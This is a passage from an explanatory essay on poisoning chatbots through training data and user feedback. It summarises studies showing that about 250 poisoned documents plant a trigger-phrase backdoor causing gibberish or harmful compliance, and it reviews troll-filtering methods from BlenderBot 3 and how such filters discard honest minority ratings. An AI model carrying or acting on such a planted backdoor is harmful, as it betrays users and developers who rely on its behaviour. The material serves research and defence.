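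Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied this kind of attacker in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish.

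They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. One likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears only in those documents, so adding clean text doesn't give the model examples that would weaken what it learned about the phrase.

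The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers use chat logs. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

However, the attacker in these experiments wrote both the question and the answer. A user who rates answers can't write both, but a chatbot is more exposed to this attack if its developer also trains it to reproduce users' messages. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors they planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

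Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. A data flywheel could weaken both arguments, because users can easily get text into the log, though not necessarily into the training data, and a developer that releases a new version every few hours lets an attacker see the result and try again.

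Neither *LLM Hypnosis* nor the study of poisoned documents reports a confirmed attack on a commercial chatbot's training loop. That is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack on an obscure subject might look like an ordinary mistake, and a developer that discovered the attack might not announce it.

### Separating helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out hostile users. They trained a small model to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using 200 messages with labels from simulated users. Their best method worked as follows:

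1. Split the data into parts, and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Have that model label the remaining part, and compare its labels with the users'. Repeat this for every part.
3. Remove all data from users who disagree with the model too often.
4. From the remaining users, remove the individual labels that disagree with the model.

The table gives the final model's error rate. In the second column, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In the third, half were "gaslight trolls", who wrote only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe.

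| Filter | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove individual labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Trolls tend to misbehave more than once, so a user's history helps distinguish them from users who mislabel an example by mistake. If eight of a user's ten labels are odd, they probably aren't mistakes. Even so, with ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples the best method removed were ones it was meant to catch.

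All the filters made things worse with gaslight trolls. These trolls supplied the only examples of subtly offensive language, so the model couldn't learn from other data that their labels were wrong. An honest user who marked such a message as unsafe could then be mistaken for a troll.

Ju and colleagues also tried a related method on 527 messages from public conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3. Again, bad messages were easier to find when the method considered the user's other messages. The test covered what users wrote, not how they rated answers.

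### What Meta learned from BlenderBot 3

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used this filtering in a real training loop. They examined 227,000 conversations from the first few months after BlenderBot 3's release and classed 60,000 as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

Hostile users often gave honest feedback. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of those that users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A like in a hostile conversation was therefore still somewhat informative, and a developer that discards all feedback from such conversations loses that information.

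When the researchers removed users whose ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions, their reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained instead on about 23,000 ratings from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, although the researchers had about four times as many ratings from users. Training on both kinds gave 89.2%.

They then used the reward model and a safety classifier to decide which of the chatbot's logged replies to encourage or discourage. They ignored positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies, up from 85.3%. Xu and colleagues show that a developer can learn from a public chatbot's conversations even when many users are hostile. But they didn't train a full-size version without the defences, so the rise doesn't show how much protection the defences gave.

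### How defences can silence honest users

A developer can limit how many examples it takes from each user. With a limit of ten, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would have needed 20 accounts to contribute 200 examples. But the limit would also apply to a programmer who reports 60 genuine errors in a language few other customers use. The developer would discard 50 of her reports and might not get them from anyone else.

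Agreement checks are more likely to discard accurate ratings from minorities, because they treat disagreement as a sign of bad data. Suppose 1,000 users rate a chatbot's answer about a tax rule, and 30 of them live in a region with a different rule. Those 30 correctly rate the answer as wrong, and the filter removes their ratings. The developer can't distinguish them from 30 coordinated trolls by the ratings alone, and would have to check the tax rule.

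Even filtering annotators for consistency can change the apparent majority view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers often aren't real preferences, so removing them may be right, but the choice of filter affects whose judgement the model learns.

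*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes testing users instead of comparing them with each other. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. The test doesn't require users to agree on every subject. But someone may honestly prefer the weaker model because its answers are shorter or easier to understand, and an attacker may judge most subjects fairly and lie about only one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests modelling the differences between users explicitly and asking for more detailed feedback, which could help a developer recognise the 30 taxpayers as a group with a different need.

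A developer has time to find a problem if it trains in batches and releases each version to a few users first. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) says that Meta planned to train the chatbot in successive large batches instead of updating it during conversations. But a small trial is unlikely to trigger a backdoor that depends on a rare phrase. Relying on average satisfaction can also lead the developer to reject a legitimate improvement. If a new version fixes an important problem for 1% of users and raises their satisfaction by 10 percentage points, but lowers everyone else's by 0.2 points, the average falls by about 0.1 points.

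A trial with little publicity may also attract too few hostile users to show what later logs will contain. Before BlenderBot 3's public launch, Meta tested it on people it had attracted through a small advertising campaign. Xu and colleagues report much less adversarial behaviour in that trial than after the launch, when news stories and social media posts brought in different users.
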